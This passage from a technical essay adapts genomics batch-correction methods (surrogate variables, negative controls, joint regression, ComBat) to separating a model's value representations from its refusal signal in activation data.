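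Later emotion studies avoid much of this difficulty by labelling the target, so that only the nuisance is unlabelled. Geneticists are usually in the same position, since they know which patients have the disease but not everything else that differed between the samples.

### Why labels for the target are not enough

The genetic methods start from a common model:

Y = Xβ + Wα + ε

Y is the data table, either samples by genes or prompts by activation dimensions. X holds the known target labels, and β is the target's effect on each gene. W holds the unknown values of the hidden factors in each sample, α holds their effects on each gene, and ε is random error. In the toy dataset, X is V, β is v, W is R and α is 10r.

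Y and X alone cannot determine β, because for any matrix c of suitable size

Xβ + Wα = X(β − cα) + (W + Xc)α

The two sides describe the same data with different target effects. In the toy dataset, setting c = −0.4 gives a target effect of v + 4r, which is the contaminated difference in means. The hidden factor becomes R − 0.4V, which is uncorrelated with the value. A method that assumes the hidden factor is uncorrelated with the target will therefore return v + 4r.

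Random assignment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls*, Gerard and Stephens (2017) split 20 tissue samples at random into two groups of ten and tested every gene for a difference. The p-values should have been spread evenly between zero and one, but they weren't in any of the three random splits. A hidden factor that is unbalanced by chance can shift thousands of genes at once, and a small set of prompts carries the same risk.

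### Surrogate variable analysis

Leek and Storey introduced surrogate variable analysis in 2007. It takes the data and the target labels, and returns a few *surrogate variables*, each with one value per sample, that stand in for the hidden factors. The original version works as follows:

1. Fit the target to each gene and keep the residuals, the part that the target does not predict.
2. Decompose the residuals into orthogonal factors and decide how many are larger than chance would produce.
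3. For each factor, find the genes that are associated with it.
4. Return to the original measurements of those genes, decompose them, and take the component that best matches the factor. This is the surrogate variable.
5. Fit every gene again, with the target and the surrogate variables together.

Step 4 is needed because residuals are uncorrelated with the target by construction, so a factor taken directly from them cannot capture any correlation between the nuisance and the target. Díaz (2017) explains in *Causality and Surrogate Variable Analysis* that the surrogate variables must span the same space as the hidden factors, though they need not match them one by one, and must be free to correlate with the target.

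In the toy dataset, step 1 subtracts (7.6, 0.8) from prompts with the value and (3, 0) from the others. The residuals are all multiples of r: −7 for V only, 3 for V and R, −3 for neither and 7 for R only. Their first principal component is exactly r, although nobody labelled the refusals. Adding these four numbers to the regression would not help. They are uncorrelated with V, so the estimated effect would remain (4.6, 0.8).

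Steps 3 and 4 change the estimate. Only the first coordinate is associated with the residual factor, so its original values, 10R + 0.6V, become the surrogate variable. The final regression then attributes the whole first coordinate to the surrogate and estimates the target effect as (0, 0.8). Projecting out the true r gives the same result, because the only coordinate that depended on refusal also depended on the value.

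Simulations show that surrogate variables can help considerably when the model is right. *An Efficient Approach to Screening Epigenome-Wide Data* (Ray, Tong and colleagues, 2016) simulated 2,000 genome sites in 600 people, with five hidden variables affecting the measurements. Without surrogate variables, the tested methods found at most 30% of the sites that truly mattered. Adding surrogate variables greatly improved detection, even when the hidden variables correlated with the target.

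Díaz's simulations are less encouraging for dominant nuisances. In the main scenario, surrogate variable analysis captured the dependence between the hidden factors and the target much better than its competitors, but did not estimate the target's effect significantly more accurately. It had a clear advantage when there were few hidden factors, many genes and sparse effects, and when the hidden factors varied less than the target. A dominant nuisance does not meet that last condition, because it varies much more than the target.

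*Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists two further drawbacks. The variables have to be recomputed for every new dataset, and they can absorb real but unlabelled biological differences.

Activations also lack the structure that step 3 relies on. A batch effect may change thousands of genes that the disease does not affect, and those genes provide a clean measurement of the batch. Directions in a language model are usually spread over many activation dimensions, so most columns will contain a little of every signal. One could replace the columns with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features might then respond to refusal and not to the value. This is only a proposal, and any errors in the dictionary would affect the results.

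### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a measurement that the target cannot affect. Geneticists use housekeeping genes, which keep basic processes running in every cell, and spike-ins, which are known quantities of foreign material added to each sample. Removal of unwanted variation (RUV) is a family of methods that use such controls to estimate W.

For the control columns, β is zero by assumption, and the model reduces to

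Y_C = Wα_C + ε_C

where C marks the controls. All the shared variation in these columns must come from the hidden factors. This also resolves the ambiguity in the previous equation. Changing β to β − cα would give the controls a target effect of −cα_C, which has to be zero. If the controls respond to every hidden factor in sufficiently different ways, so that the rows of α_C are linearly independent, the only solution is c = 0.

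Gerard and Stephens describe two ways to use this. RUV2 estimates W by factor analysis of the controls, which is similar to principal component analysis but lets the amount of noise differ between columns. It then regresses every column on the target and the estimated W. RUV4 first regresses every column on the target alone, estimates α from the residuals, and then uses the controls to estimate how much of the apparent target effect comes from the hidden factors.

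Suppose we apply RUV4 to the toy dataset after adding a third coordinate that equals 5R and does not respond to the value. The difference in means becomes (4.6, 0.8, 2). Since the third coordinate is a control, its difference of 2 must come entirely from refusal. The residuals show that refusal affects the first coordinate twice as strongly as the third and does not affect the second, so refusal contributes 4 to the first coordinate. Subtracting this contribution leaves (0.6, 0.8), the true value vector. Unlike orthogonal projection, RUV4 preserves the part of v that lies along r, because it measures refusal in a coordinate that the value does not affect.

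The quality of the nuisance estimate depends heavily on the choice of controls. In *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data*, RUV methods performed worst with spike-ins alone and best when the researchers added controls chosen from the data. A good control must respond to the nuisance but not to the target, and spike-ins may not respond to every kind of nuisance.

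Choosing negative controls from confounded data can select the wrong columns. *Transcriptome analysis of human brain tissue identifies reduced expression of complement complex C1Q Genes in Rett syndrome* compared six patients with six control subjects, discarded the 5,000 genes that differed most between the groups, and used the rest as negative controls. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the original toy dataset, the groups with and without the value differ by 0.98 standard deviations on the first coordinate and 0.80 on the second. The second therefore looks like the better control, even though it carries the value and no refusal.

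*Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts any set of control genes that improves the correction on several measures, even if the genes are not ideal controls. This practical approach is reasonable when there are known biological facts to check the correction against, but researchers looking for values in a language model have fewer such facts.

### Prompts as negative controls

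It is hard to name an activation dimension that a value cannot affect, so researchers could use rows of the table as controls instead of columns. The control prompts would vary refusal while holding the value fixed, like the balanced prompts suggested earlier for projection, but the calculation would not need refusal labels:

1. Write groups of prompts that express the value to the same degree, and include some in each group that the model refuses and some that it answers.
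2. Subtract each group's mean activation from its members.
3. Pool the results and compute their principal components.
4. Project the leading components out of the main dataset before estimating the value direction.

In the toy dataset, activations within each group differ only along r, so the procedure recovers r exactly, no matter how often refusal and the value occur together in the main dataset. Neutral text is the simplest such control set. Its target is fixed at zero, but it isn't chosen to make refusal vary.

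The nearest equivalent in genetics is the replicate, a sample that a laboratory measures more than once. Differences between replicates cannot come from biology. *A new normalization for Nanostring nCounter gene expression data* describes RUV-III, a method that uses these differences to estimate the model's α, the direction in which the nuisance moves the data. It then uses α and the control genes to estimate W, the amount of the nuisance in each sample, and subtracts the estimated nuisance from the data.

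A researcher without control columns could treat every column as a control. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* reports good results from a related method that does this with replicate samples, provided that the experiment randomises the samples properly. The method cannot work if the target and the batch always coincide. In RUV-III, treating every column as a control makes the amount subtracted equal to the score along the nuisance direction, so the correction is an orthogonal projection. In the toy dataset, control prompts alone would therefore give the right r but leave (0, 0.8) instead of v.

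Recovering v exactly would also require a measurement of refusal that doesn't depend on the value. In the toy dataset, the score along (0.8, −0.6) is such a measurement. It equals 8R for every prompt, so dividing it by 0.8 gives the amount to subtract along r. But we can identify the direction (0.8, −0.6) only because we already know v.

This use of control prompts to separate refusal from values still needs testing. The matching does not have to be perfect. If the value were 10 percentage points more common among the refused control prompts than the answered ones, the estimated direction would be proportional to 10r + 0.1v. Projecting it out of the contaminated difference would leave a second coordinate of 0.76 instead of 0.80, still better than the 0.66 left by an estimate from the main dataset.

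Producing the prompts may be harder than analysing them. Resampling answers to one borderline prompt would produce replicates with identical activations just before the answer. Activations from the answers themselves would differ, but partly because refusals are worded differently. Rewording requests until the model switches between refusing and complying would avoid these problems, but the new wording may also change the topic, the apparent harm or the value itself. If a model expresses a value mainly by refusing, no prompts can vary either the value or refusal while holding the other fixed.

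### How many factors to remove

Most of these procedures also require the user to choose how many factors to remove. Removing too few leaves some of the nuisance, and removing too many also removes some of the target.

The 50% rule chooses the number of components by explained variance. It is easy to apply, but the result depends on the neutral texts. Transcripts about a hundred topics will have more topic components than transcripts about one. None of the emotion studies above gives a statistical reason for stopping at 50%.

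Surrogate variable analysis offers two formal ways to choose the number of factors. The first is a permutation test, which shuffles the residuals within each column to destroy the variation that columns share, then keeps the factors that explain more variance than they would in the shuffled data. The second uses a mathematical approximation for large datasets. *Gene expression meta-analysis in the prefrontal cortex*, from 2026, uses this approximation but limits the number further according to sample size. With activations, both methods would probably find a great many factors, since topic, grammar and style all create shared variation. Neither method estimates how many of those factors are nuisances.

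Geneticists often decide how many factors to remove by checking the results. The Rett syndrome study removed two because that was the smallest number that stopped the mix of cell types from determining how the samples clustered. The PRPS study tried a range of numbers and compared the results using statistical measures and prior biological knowledge. It reports that RUV-III usually, but not always, still works well when the number of factors is set too high.

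*Positive controls*, known effects that a good correction should preserve, can show when a correction has removed real signal. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression in innate and adaptive immune cells* describes a study that used 575 housekeeping genes as negative controls and 193 well-established genetic effects as positive controls. The researchers compared four RUV methods by how many of these effects each one detected, and chose their method partly on that basis.

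The same approach could set the number of components to remove from activations, although this too is a proposal. A researcher would split the control prompts in two and estimate the components on one half. They would then remove components one at a time until refused and answered prompts in the other half no longer differed by more than sampling error. They would stop earlier if a known value-related effect began to weaken. In the toy dataset, removing one component removes all the refusal signal. The only component left to remove would be the second axis, which contains all that remains of the value signal.

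## Modelling the nuisance and the target together

The corrections described so far estimate the nuisance, remove it and look for the target in what remains. A researcher who has labels for both can instead estimate the two effects together. Joint estimation keeps the part of the target that lies along the nuisance direction, whereas projection destroys it. This works only if the dataset contains enough prompts in which either the value or refusal occurs without the other.

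### One regression with two labels

The model is the one Nygaard and colleagues use for batches, with vectors in place of single measurements:

h = a + V·β + R·γ + ε

Here, a is the average activation for answered prompts without the value, β is the effect of the value, γ is the effect of refusal and ε is random error. Least squares finds the a, β and γ that predict the activations most closely. In the toy dataset the fit is exact, with β = v and γ = 10r.

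Stratification gives the same result by hand. One splits the prompts into answered and refused, and takes the difference in means for the value within each part:

answered: (0.6, 0.8) − (0, 0) = (0.6, 0.8)

refused: (10.6, 0.8) − (10, 0) = (0.6, 0.8)

Both differences equal the full v. Refusal doesn't vary within either part, so it cannot contribute to either difference, and there is no need to estimate r first. With noisy data, the two differences would be slightly unequal. The regression averages them, giving more weight to the part that has more prompts of both kinds.

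The version of LEACE that uses the true refusal labels left 0.84·v. With a single target, joint regression always gives the same direction as that kind of erasure and changes only the length. Erasure subtracts what refusal predicts about the activations. Regression also subtracts what refusal predicts about the value label, which leaves 84% of the label's variance, so it divides 0.84·v by 0.84 and recovers v. Erasing with labels is therefore enough for someone who wants only a direction for one value. Regression also gives the correct effect size, a correct standard error and a way to handle many labels at once.

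Modelling the two together also changes how much of the variance the value appears to explain. In the toy dataset, the value label alone explains 21% of the variance, nearly all of it because the label overlaps with refusal. Once refusal is included, adding the value label explains only another 0.8%. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) regresses hidden states on the task, the current token and the model's output scores, and reports both kinds of figure because these predictors overlap.

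### When the value and refusal always coincide

Suppose the model refuses every prompt with the value and answers every other prompt. V and R are then identical columns, and the data contain only two activations, (0, 0) and (10.6, 0.8). The regression fits perfectly with β = v and γ = 10r, with β = 10r + v and γ = 0, or with any other β and γ that sum to 10r + v. No method can tell these solutions apart from the data alone, even with more prompts of the same kind.

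Software may return an answer anyway. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large coefficients so that the solution is always unique. Here the penalty alone would split the total equally, giving a value effect of about (5.3, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.66 with v.

In a milder case, the model refuses every prompt with the value but also refuses some prompts without it. Comparing refused prompts with and without the value then still gives v. The data can't show whether the value has the same effect in answered prompts, because no answered prompt has the value.

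### Interactions and imperfect labels

The regression above assumes that the value shifts activations by the same amount whether or not the model refuses. If the shift is v in answered prompts and v + w in refused ones, their average is v + w/2, which equals neither shift. It is better to report the two shifts separately and compare them. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses the general form of this idea. It takes activations from prompts covering every combination of the factors and splits them into an overall mean, a term for each factor and terms for their interactions.

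Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied a two-by-two version to a pair of labels that usually agree: whether a model's answer is correct, and whether the model later judges it to be correct. Let A be the mean activation for correct answers that the model endorses, B for correct answers it rejects, C for wrong answers it endorses and D for wrong answers it rejects. The two effects are

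correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Any interaction cancels in both. Their sum is A − D, so comparing the cases where the labels agree cannot separate the two effects.

Cases B and C, where correctness and the model's endorsement disagree, show which effect is stronger. In four models, Lu took an ordinary difference in means between correct and incorrect answers on mathematics questions and tested it on film questions, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, the difference in means tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with a probability between 0.57 and 0.87 for a random pair.

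Separating the effects did not produce a good correctness direction. The self-judgement direction carried over from one subject to the other in all eight tests, but the correctness direction still followed the model's judgement, so it ranked the answers the model had misjudged the wrong way round. This may be because the self-judgement label is only a yes or no. Among the answers a model endorses, it may endorse the correct ones more firmly, and the label cannot adjust for that.

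Refusal labels have the same weakness. Suppose a classifier mislabels a random 10% of the prompts in the toy dataset, with errors in both directions. Among the prompts it labels as refused, 95% of those with the value are real refusals, compared with 79% of those without it. The gap is also 16 percentage points among the prompts it labels as answered. The estimated value effect is therefore v + 1.6·r instead of v, with a cosine of 0.84. The confounding was 4·r without any adjustment, so labels that are 90% accurate remove only 60% of it. Because refusal is so much larger than the value, the remaining 1.6·r is still longer than v. Refusal labels are worth checking by hand before anyone relies on the regression.

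### Cleaning first and testing afterwards

Biologists often split the joint model into two steps, and research on batch effects has shown how this fails. The usual tool for removing batch effects is ComBat (Johnson, Li and Rabinovic, 2007). For each gene, it estimates how much each batch shifts the measurements and changes their spread, then reverses both effects. Estimates from small batches are unreliable, so ComBat stabilises them using information from all the genes. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of similar corrections for brain scans, describes this as partial pooling.

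If the groups under study are unevenly spread over the batches, plain batch correction removes part of the group difference too. To avoid this, ComBat lets the user specify the groups, then estimates group and batch effects together and subtracts only the batch effects. The analyst then tests the cleaned data for group differences.

The estimated difference is the same as in a single joint model, but its standard error is wrong. Subtracting an estimated batch effect adds the error of that estimate to every sample in the batch, and a test that treats the cleaned samples as independent does not account for this error.

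Nygaard and colleagues worked out the size of the mistake for two groups, A and B. Within batch i, the variance of the estimated group difference is σ²/νᵢ, where σ² is the variance of a single measurement and

νᵢ = 1 / (1/nᵢA + 1/nᵢB)

with nᵢA and nᵢB the numbers of samples from each group. Adding up the νᵢ gives ν, the effective size. The test on cleaned data instead uses the nominal size ν₀, which comes from the same formula with the totals for all batches.

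Take 120 samples, with 10 from A and 50 from B in the first batch and 50 from A and 10 from B in the second:

ν = 1/(1/10 + 1/50) + 1/(1/50 + 1/10) = 8.33 + 8.33 = 16.7

ν₀ = 1/(1/60 + 1/60) = 30

The test understates the variance by a factor of 30/16.7 = 1.8, and the standard error by a factor of 1.34. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives then gives about 14%, and one meant to give 0.1% gives about 1.4%, which is 14 times the intended rate. The larger inflation at strict thresholds is worse for anyone who tests thousands of genes and keeps only the most extreme.

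Adding more samples in the same proportions doesn't help. With 1,200 samples, the sizes are 167 and 300, and the factor is still 1.8. For two groups in two batches, ν/ν₀ equals 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between group and batch. In the toy dataset that ratio is 0.84, so the variance would be understated by a factor of only 1.2.

### The dispute over 2,011 genes

Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment comparing a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. It had 34 samples of one, 11 of the other and 60 from other treatments, spread over 17 chips. Several chips held samples of only one of the two drugs. When they ran ComBat with the groups protected and then tested for differences, they found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs. When they instead included the chip as a variable in a single model, they found 11 genes.

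Towfic, Kusko and Zeskind, who ran the original experiment, objected in *Letter to the Editor response* (2016). They point out that each sample had two measurements on the same chip, and that the figure of 11 came from averaging the two. When they kept both measurements, modelled the correlation between them and still included the chip in the model, they found 1,474 differences. The contrast between 2,011 and 11 therefore depends partly on how repeated measurements are handled, and nobody knows the true number of differences.

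In a second reanalysis, of 30 samples in three batches, the counts were 1,003 and 377. The formula gives that design an effective size of 6.8, against a nominal 7.2, so the imbalance explains very little of the difference between the counts. The number of genes that pass a threshold can change a lot even when the p-values change only slightly.

Random data give clearer evidence, because every positive result is false. Nygaard and colleagues generated random numbers for 20,000 genes, with groups split 1:5 and 5:1 between two batches, and added a batch effect to 10% of the genes. After they ran ComBat with the groups protected, the p-values were too small, to a similar extent with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples.

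### ComBat on random data

In *Simulating ComBat*, Zindler, Frieling and colleagues (2020) repeated this kind of test for DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. They drew random values for 758,289 sites, using each site's real mean and spread, and assigned 48 imaginary samples to cases and controls on six chips. They then corrected for chip and for position on the chip with a standard software package that automatically preserves any difference between cases and controls.

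When cases and controls were unevenly spread over the chips, an average of 109,097 sites differed "significantly" after correction for multiple testing. The average was 5,597 with a random layout and 3,160 with a balanced one. When they turned protection off, false positives almost disappeared, but in the unbalanced layout ComBat then hid real differences that they had added to the data. With artificial batch effects added, the unbalanced layout also produced about 42,000 false positives on average without any batch correction.

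The false positives in the balanced layout seem to contradict Nygaard and colleagues, whose effective and nominal sizes are equal when the design is balanced. A second error explains part of the discrepancy. Correcting for six chips and eight positions requires estimating 12 additional quantities, which leaves 34 independent pieces of information about the noise. The later test uses 46, so it underestimates the noise variance by a factor of about 1.35. The test statistics were inflated by a factor of 1.72.

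This error shrinks when there are few batches. *ComBat-met* (Wang, 2025) simulated 20 samples in two balanced batches, where the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.06. Both a joint model and ComBat on suitably transformed data kept the false positive rate near 5% in most cases.

Zindler and colleagues also copied the designs of two published cautionary reports and filled them with random numbers. One report had found 9,612 differing sites after ComBat, and random data gave an average of 11,271. The other had found 94,191, and random data gave 103,189. The design and the correction could therefore produce about as many differing sites as the reports had found, without any biological differences. The team looked for other studies to check, but none of the 54 papers they found described its design in enough detail.

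### Repairing the two-step method

One can keep the two steps if the second allows for the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, start from the fact that cleaned samples are no longer independent. Each has had an estimate subtracted from it that depends on the other samples. The design determines the resulting correlations, so one can calculate them without looking at the measurements. Their method, ComBat+Cor, has three steps:

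1. Clean the data with ComBat as usual.
2. Calculate the matrix of correlations between samples from the group and batch labels, and add a little artificial noise so that the matrix has an inverse.
3. Test for group differences with generalised least squares, a form of regression that takes a correlation matrix into account.

They tested it on simulated data with the layout of a real bladder cancer study, whose five batches contained 11, 14, 0, 0 and 15 cancer samples and 0, 4, 4, 5 and 4 controls. Three batches have only one kind of sample, so they add nothing to the effective size, which is 6.3 against a nominal 11.9. The formula predicts a false positive rate of about 16%, and simulations with equally noisy batches gave 15% to 16%.

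The table shows the results when batches also differed in noise level, either slightly or by a lot. The target false positive rate is 5%.

| Method | False positives, small noise differences | Real effects found | False positives, large noise differences | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.3% | 97.3% | 22.6% | 93.1% |
| Joint model | 5.1% | 98.5% | 8.1% | 90.0% |
| ComBat, then a test | 18.3% | 99.6% | 3.4% | 98.2% |
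| ComBat+Cor | 4.8% | 98.6% | 0.6% | 94.0% |

When batches differ only slightly in noise, ComBat+Cor works as well as the joint model. If the differences are large, the joint model has too many false positives because it assumes that every batch is equally noisy, and ComBat+Cor becomes too conservative. On the multiple sclerosis data, Li and colleagues found 1,928 genes with ComBat and none with ComBat+Cor.

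The same error occurs when a researcher removes refusal from activations while protecting the value labels, then calculates a confidence interval from the cleaned activations. The simplest fix is to resample the original prompts many times and repeat the whole procedure, including the estimate of refusal, on each sample. Resampling the cleaned activations would not correct the error. A later section covers a further problem with classifiers trained on cleaned data.

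### Joint estimation of many concepts

Values seldom come one at a time, and joint regression extends easily to hundreds of labels. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, used it to estimate directions for 256 visual concepts, such as colours and materials, in a model that embeds images and captions in a shared space. They worked with 18,211 photographs of objects. If Y is the table of labels and Z the table of embeddings, both with their averages subtracted, the directions are the rows of

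B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ · YᵀZ/n

where n is the number of images and α is the ridge penalty. The last factor, YᵀZ/n, contains the contaminated differences in means, up to a scale for each concept. The inverse corrects them for how often the concepts occur together.

The method needs a label for every concept on every image. A language model tagging freely at first gave each image about eight tags. When Zhou and Gerych had it answer yes or no for every concept, the average rose to 22.5. The regression would have counted every concept omitted from the free tags as absent.

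They also trained small networks, called adapters, that transform the embeddings. Some adapters learned only to match images with captions, and others also learned to push the concept directions apart. The table gives the typical (root mean square) cosine between two directions and the results of a test of whether directions can be combined by adding them. For the test, they summed the directions for ten concepts in an image and checked whether that image was among the five closest to the sum, out of 278.

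| Adapter training | How they estimated directions | Typical cosine | Image found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | Difference in means | 0.171 | 57.2% |
| Matching only | Joint regression | 0.111 | 57.5% |
| Difference-in-means directions pushed apart | Difference in means | 0.124 | 62.0% |
| Joint regression directions pushed apart | Joint regression | 0.057 | 72.8% |

Joint regression alone removed about a third of the overlap but hardly changed the retrieval test results. Training the adapters produced the larger gain, but it changes the embeddings, so it can't show what a model already represents. Only the regression step is therefore relevant to finding values, and nobody has yet shown that it works as well on language model activations.

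Differences in means were still better than ConceptBasis at recognising single concepts, scoring 0.907 against 0.868 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did better because correlated concepts help identify the target, so a contaminated direction can be the better detector on data where the same correlations hold.

When one label has a much larger effect than another, the ridge penalty leaves some of the larger effect in the estimate of the smaller one. In the toy dataset, ConceptBasis's penalty of 0.01 would give a value effect of 0.95·v + 0.17·r, which has a cosine of 0.99 with v. A penalty ten times as large would give 0.69·v + 0.89·r, with a cosine of 0.86. Joint regression also controls only for concepts that have labels, and adding more labels is not always safe. The next section covers which variables to adjust for.

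*Do You CARE to Generalize?* tests a different kind of joint fit on language models. Its method, CARE, trains one classifier that combines a shared direction with an additional direction for each context. In one experiment, the concept was whether a prompt was harmful, and the context was whether it was direct or disguised as a role-play or hypothetical. The two labels agreed in 95% of the training prompts. In the test sets, the labels agreed equally often, were uncorrelated, or had the reverse correlation.

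| Method, Gemma-2B | Same as training | No correlation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.7% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Shared direction, fitted first | 94.3% | 71.0% | 47.0% |
| Shared direction, fitted jointly | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |

Fitting the shared direction first and the contexts afterwards helped little, because the first step had already absorbed the confounding. The joint fit was much more robust in Gemma. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reached at most 51.5% on the reversed data, compared with 22.7% for the difference in means at the same layer, but this is no better than guessing. The main comparison also omits the simplest baseline, an average of the differences in means within each context.

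### A balanced design for refusal and one value

If the value and refusal labels disagree on only 5% of prompts, even a correct joint model has little data for separating the two. Of 400 prompts, 190 would have both the value and refusal, 190 would have neither, and only 10 would have each one alone. The effective group size would be 19, compared with 100 if the four groups were equal, so the 400 prompts would provide as much information as 76 balanced ones.

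*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how topic imbalance in the data affects steering vectors for ten concepts. Vectors from data with a natural mix of topics scored 0.565 on a steering benchmark. Vectors from an equally large dataset with about 90% of its examples from one cluster of topics scored 0.306 and had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction.

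A balanced design writes the prompts in sets of four. The example below is for the value of tradition.

| | Answer expected | Refusal expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | My family has lit a harvest bonfire for generations, and I want to keep the custom alive. Explain how to apply for a permit. | My family has lit a harvest bonfire for generations, and I want to keep the custom alive. Explain how to forge a permit. |
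| No tradition | My family has a large field behind the house, and I want to light a bonfire in it. Explain how to apply for a permit. | My family has a large field behind the house, and I want to light a bonfire in it. Explain how to forge a permit. |

The first sentence carries the value and the second should decide whether the model refuses. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Write a few hundred sets on different subjects.
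2. Run the model several times on each prompt and record how often it refuses. Rewrite the sets in which it doesn't behave as planned.
3. In each set, subtract the activation without the value from the activation with it, once for the answered pair and once for the refused pair.
4. Average each kind of difference over all sets, and compare the two averages.

If the two averages agree, their mean is the value direction. If they differ by more than sampling error, the model represents the value differently when it is about to refuse, and the two cases need separate directions. Both prompts in a pair end with the same request, so harmfulness and grammar cancel along with refusal, and the researcher doesn't need to know what makes up the refusal direction. Resampling whole sets instead of single prompts gives a fair standard error.

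This design shows how the model represents values expressed in requests. Values expressed in the model's own answers are harder to balance, because refusals are short and leave little room to express anything else.

### Where balance is impossible

When a dataset is moderately unbalanced, it is better to fit a joint regression on all the prompts than to discard some to balance the groups. With 1,000 prompts in the proportions of the toy dataset, making the four groups equal would mean discarding 400, which would leave an effective size of 150. Joint regression on all 1,000 has an effective size of 210.

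If the model refuses nearly all prompts that express the value, researchers can sometimes use only the prompts it answers, provided that enough of those express the value. Refusal is then constant, so it needs no adjustment. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which studies how models rank competing values, came close to this by accident, because one of its models, from the Mistral family, refused in only five of 15,160 responses, too few to estimate a refusal direction. A value direction estimated from such data does not include refusal, but it may not hold for prompts that the model refuses.

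When the value and refusal always occur together, the information needed to separate them has to come from other prompts. One could estimate the effect of refusal from prompts without the value and subtract it from the contaminated difference. In the toy dataset this gives (10.6, 0.8) − (10, 0) = v. But the result is very sensitive to the estimated size of the refusal effect. If refusal were 10% stronger in the other prompts, the subtraction would leave (−0.4, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.45 with v.

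Projection is safer if the other prompts give the right direction for refusal but an unreliable size. The true value effect could then be (10.6, 0.8) minus any multiple of r. All these candidates have the same second coordinate, so the data determine that part, and projecting out r returns it as (0, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.80 with v. A researcher who reports the projected vector should say that the part of the value effect along r is unknown.

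## Removing too much, and adjusting for the wrong variable

Joint regression and balanced designs both treat refusal as separate from the value. If refusal is partly a result of the value, adjusting for it can remove the signal the researcher is looking for, even if the calculation is correct. In genomics, *overcorrection* means removing real target signal along with the nuisance. It can happen because a method removes too much variation or because it adjusts for a variable that the target affects. Adjusting for such a variable can also create spurious associations.

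### Signals that nobody declared

Surrogate variable analysis estimates hidden factors from the data and the target labels, and it protects only the effects that the user declares. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, tested what happens to undeclared effects. They used gene expression data from human stem cell lines, some left undifferentiated and some grown for eight days towards one of two early tissue types. They declared only the treatment and removed the 27 surrogate variables that the automatic setting produced.

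The declared effect became much clearer. Samples stopped clustering by scan date, and the p-value for PAX6, a gene known to respond to one of the treatments, fell from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁵³.

The correction also removed other real effects. RPS4Y1 lies on the Y chromosome, so only male cells express it, and in the original data male lines had more than 256 times the expression of female lines. The correction entirely removed this difference and the effect of GSTT1 copy number (the number of copies of that gene a person carries). Each effect survived when Jaffe and colleagues declared it alongside the treatment.

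Several cell lines had also failed to switch on PAX6 under the treatment that normally activates it, and the cleaned data no longer showed this. The surrogate variables had probably come to encode which cell line each sample came from. Each line has one sex and one GSTT1 copy number, so removing the differences between lines would remove the effects of both.

The same thing happens in the toy dataset if a researcher declares only refusal. Once refusal is fitted, the residuals are all multiples of v, so the value becomes the surrogate variable and the correction deletes it. Similarly, a researcher who declares benevolence and removes everything else that varies systematically should not then search the cleaned activations for honesty. Jaffe and colleagues point out that each new question requires processing the original data again.

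Declaring an effect in the wrong form can also distort it. In 269 brain samples from people of all ages, expression of the gene CNDP1 changed mainly between birth and age ten. When Jaffe and colleagues declared age as two straight lines, one before birth and one after, the cleaned data showed the change spread over the first 50 years. A more flexible curve preserved the original pattern. Declaring a value as a yes-or-no label is a similar simplification. If activations depend on how strongly a text expresses the value, the differences among the "yes" texts count as unexplained variation and may end up in the surrogate variables.

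### Too many components and too many batches

The number of factors removed matters even when each one captures some real nuisance. *Interrogating population structure and its impact on association tests* (Qin, Elston and Zhu, 2011) used the genotypes of 697 people from seven populations and a simulated trait. Nine genes influenced the trait, and population had no direct effect on it. The study tested 3,205 genes, adjusting for different numbers of principal components of the genotypes.

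| Adjustment, besides age, sex and smoking | Significant genes | Truly causal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 2 |
| Reported ethnicity | 59 | 2 |
| 10 components | 8 | 2 |
| 15 components | 7 | 2 |
| 100 components | 3 | 2 |
| 200 components | 0 | 0 |

Adjusting for up to 100 components removed false discoveries and kept the two strongest causal genes. Adjusting for 200 removed those two genes as well. Data on 697 people have at most 696 components, so the first 200 must account for at least 28.7% of the genotype variation, including some of the variation in the causal genes. These results come from a single simulated dataset, so the exact number of components at which the causal genes are lost means little.

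Correcting for many batches can also remove real signal. *Correcting for experiment-specific variability in expression compendia can remove underlying signals* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network trained on 989 bacterial samples to generate 6,000 artificial ones. The researchers split these at random into between one and 6,000 batches and added a different random shift to each batch. They then subtracted the estimated shifts and compared the main patterns in the corrected data with those in the 6,000 samples before the shifts were added.

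With few batches, the correction restored much of the original structure. As the number of batches grew, the corrected data became steadily less like the original, until they resembled it no more than shuffled data did. The uncorrected data lost their structure with only a few batches but regained it as the number grew. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated human data, with a different correction method, and when they simulated whole experiments instead of separate samples.

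The loss occurs because subtracting the mean of a batch of n random samples also removes, on average, 1/n of their real variance. That is 1.7% with 100 batches of 60 samples, half with 3,000 pairs, and all of it with 6,000 batches of one sample. Results on the uncorrected data recover as the number of batches grows because the total variance of the batch shifts stays about the same. With ten batches, that variance lies in at most nine directions, where it can exceed the biological variance. With thousands of batches, it is spread over many more directions, so there is less in each.

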